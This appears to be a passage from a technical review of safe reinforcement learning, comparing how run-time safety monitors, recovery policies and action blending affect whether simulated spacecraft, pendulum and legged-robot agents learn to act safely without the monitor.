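Hamilton and colleagues tested directly whether agents come to depend on a safety monitor. They use the term *run time assurance* for any monitor that checks a policy's actions and intervenes to keep the system safe. They trained ten agents in each of 88 set-ups, which combined three simulated tasks, several monitors and two learning algorithms. The algorithms were SAC, which reuses stored data, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from recent actions and treats them as the current policy's own.

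One task is to keep a pendulum upright. In the other two, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, moving in either two or three dimensions. The monitors enforce a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. Two of the four monitors are explicit and implicit versions of Simplex, and the other two are filters, which change the proposed action just enough to keep the system safe.

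Hamilton and colleagues trained some agents without a monitor, with or without a penalty for speeding. They trained others with a monitor, either alone, with a small penalty for each intervention, or with the executed action recorded in place of the agent's proposal. They then tested each agent with the monitor on and off, and counted it as dependent if its success and return fell sharply without the monitor.

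These are the results for PPO agents trained with a monitor on the two-dimensional docking task, where a good docking earns about 2 points:

| Monitor in training | Penalty | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Return, on | Return, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | No | 85% | 83% | −22.5 | −18.3 |
| Implicit Simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 2.0 | −22.4 |
| Explicit filter | No | 96% | 23% | −18.8 | −18.5 |
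| Implicit filter | No | 96% | 19% | −17.5 | −17.9 |
| Explicit Simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Implicit Simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| Explicit filter | Yes | 93% | 80% | 1.8 | −15.3 |
| Implicit filter | Yes | 95% | 77% | 2.0 | −15.9 |

Only explicit Simplex with the penalty produced agents that docked well and kept a high return without the monitor. In three dimensions, the penalty also worked with implicit Simplex and nearly as well with the explicit filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always risks dependence, that the outcome varies with the random seed, and that a penalty makes dependence less likely. They recommend explicit Simplex with a penalty if training has to be safe. Otherwise, training without a monitor but with a penalty for speeding gave the most consistent results.

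Recording the executed action had the worst effect on PPO. On the pendulum, those agents averaged a return of 851 with the monitor. Without it, they averaged 307 and lost control after about 65 of the 200 steps. They never docked without the monitor in the docking tasks. SAC agents trained the same way balanced the pendulum equally well with the monitor on or off. They rarely docked under any set-up, so the docking tests can't show whether SAC is less prone to dependence.

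The implicit filter in three dimensions intervened on almost every step. With it on, three groups of PPO agents with different training had the same average return to four decimal places. The actions the agents proposed no longer affected the results, so the agents could learn nothing useful from those results.

### What the test for dependence measures

If an agent performs much worse without the monitor, it needs the monitor, but training with the monitor didn't necessarily cause that need. In two-dimensional docking, Hamilton and colleagues tested agents that had trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty. These agents docked 73 per cent of the time with implicit Simplex and 27 per cent without it. They can't have learned to rely on a monitor, because they trained without one. Their reward gave them no reason to obey the speed limit, and the same is true of agents that trained with a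 monitor but no penalty.

The results for the penalised agents are better evidence that the monitor itself can interfere with learning. Agents trained with implicit Simplex and its penalty docked 46 per cent of the time when run without the monitor. In the same set of experiments, agents trained with a penalty for speeding but no monitor docked 93 per cent of the time.

Even this comparison is confounded, because the penalties differ greatly in size. The penalty was 0.001 points for an intervention and at least 0.1 for a speeding step. The agents trained with implicit Simplex triggered about 108 interventions per episode when tested with it, so they lost only about 0.11 points per episode. A larger intervention penalty might have removed the dependence, but Hamilton and colleagues leave that test to future work.

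An agent can also pass the test by behaving badly both with the monitor on and with it off. Without a penalty, explicit Simplex produced almost equal docking rates in the two cases, but both returns were around −20. Only the speeding penalty is large enough to explain this. With the monitor on, it comes to about 0.1 points per intervention, so the spacecraft's speed probably stayed just above the limit while the monitor held it back.

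Small differences between monitors deserve little weight. Hamilton and colleagues trained four groups of ten agents on two-dimensional docking with a speeding penalty and no monitor. The groups should differ only by chance, yet their success rates without a monitor ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. The best monitored agents had returns within the range of these groups' returns, so there is no clear evidence that safe exploration improved final performance on this task.

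### Learning from steps the recovery policy took

PPO has trouble with recorded actions because it adjusts the network according to how likely the network was to choose each action, and during an intervention the network didn't choose the action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in simulated walking robots. Its monitor gives control to a recovery policy whenever the robot's height and tilt are too far from normal. The range of permitted heights and tilts grows during training.

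Consider an episode in which the network chooses two actions and the recovery policy chooses the third. The probability of the whole episode is a product that contains one factor for each choice. Changing the network's weights changes the first two factors but not the third, so the third disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\nabla\log\pi^{L}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,G\Big]$$

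The sum covers only steps inside the permitted region $\mathcal{R}$, where the network acts. The return *G* still includes rewards from the recovery steps, so if the network's second action leads to a fall on the third step, the fall counts against that action. The formula doesn't need the probability of the recovery policy's action, so it works with a controller that always takes the same action in a given state.

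Daneshmand and colleagues describe SAILR as leaving this bias uncorrected, but SAILR ends the agent's record at the first intervention, so the backup's later actions never enter the update. This also means the agent learns nothing from the rest of the episode.

SafeExplorer also calculates the value of a handover directly. Recovery steps earn no reward in training, so if recovery takes *k* steps, the value at the handover is γᵏ times the value of the state where the network regains control. This discount penalizes leaving the region. With γ at 0.99, a 20-step recovery removes 18 per cent of the later value, and a 159-step recovery, the average on one robot, removes 80 per cent. The network also learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

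### Training falls and the cost of a bad recovery policy

Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times on three robots: HalfCheetah, which moves in a vertical plane, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The recovery policies also fell while learning, before the main training began. The last column counts those falls against a single training run:

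| Robot | Falls, plain PPO | Falls, SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction, main training only | Reduction, all falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The larger reductions apply to someone who already has a recovery controller. If forty runs share one controller, the reductions that count all falls rise to 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold.

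A method with no recovery policy can also do well on this measure. Constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep expected falls below a set limit, had 838 falls on Ant, far fewer than SafeExplorer when falls from training the recovery policy are included. But its reward was less than half of SafeExplorer's, and on Go1 it had more than twice as many falls as plain PPO.

Correcting the gradient wasn't enough by itself. On HalfCheetah, the version with only that correction earned the lowest reward. On Ant, all ten runs with the imitation step reached the target reward, while no version without it reached the target in more than two of ten runs.

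Over the course of training, the recovery policy acted on an average of 7.8 per cent of steps on HalfCheetah, 27.6 per cent on Ant and 12.9 per cent on Go1. By the end, its share had fallen to zero on HalfCheetah and Ant but was still about 5 per cent on Go1. Part of the decline comes from the growing region, which would make interventions rarer even if the learned policy didn't improve.

Tests with the recovery policy switched off are more informative. On Ant, the learned policy earned a reward of 3,124 by itself, no worse than the 2,698 it earned late in training. On Go1, it earned less alone than with the recovery policy available. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the system. Their gradient maximises the return of the two policies together, so it doesn't by itself produce a policy that can act alone.

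All of this assumes a competent recovery policy. On a simulated two-legged walker, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO and stopped the robot from learning its task. Their reward during their own training didn't predict these failures. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a candidate before training anything else, by starting it in states where the robot would otherwise fall and measuring how often it prevents the fall.

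The problem is milder in Ant, where 8.7 per cent of recoveries ended in a fall. A version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO fell about 52,000 times there, more than PPO with no recovery policy. This isn't a fair test of the original method, because the adaptation replaced the learned risk estimate with SafeExplorer's fixed region and stored the proposed actions, which don't suit PPO.

### Replacing the switch with a blend

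Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that the hard switch is part of the problem, because an intervention removes the learned policy's gradient, as deferring does under agent-chosen switching. Their method, AutoSafe, instead executes a weighted average of the two actions. The fallback action's weight, λ, is 0 where the system is safe and rises towards 1 as danger increases, and the learned policy's weight is 1 − λ. The blend also reduces exploration near danger, because it multiplies the size of the learned policy's random variation by 1 − λ. The learning signal shrinks by the same factor, so it halves at λ = 0.5 and vanishes at λ = 1, as it does when a hard switch intervenes.

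Cao and colleagues derive the smallest weight on the safe action that keeps the risk of an unsafe action below a chosen level. Suppose the learned policy's action has an average safety margin of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the safe action has a margin of 4, and the designer wants the average to stay at least two standard deviations above the limit of zero. A weight of 0.2 is just enough, because it raises the average to 1.6 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.8.

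The calculation assumes that safety changes linearly between the two actions. This assumption fails when a pillar stands between two safe paths. Cao and colleagues point out that a blend of two valid actions is also valid, but "valid" here means only that the motors can carry it out.

In simulation, AutoSafe kept systems about as safe as standard filters did, and it performed the tasks as well as or better than other safe-learning methods. It also trained a real cart to balance a pole.

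Blending could still make the learned policy depend on the safe controller. If the best steering command is 1, the safe controller proposes 0, and λ is 0.5, the learned policy earns the most reward by proposing 2. Without the blend, the policy would steer twice as hard as it should.
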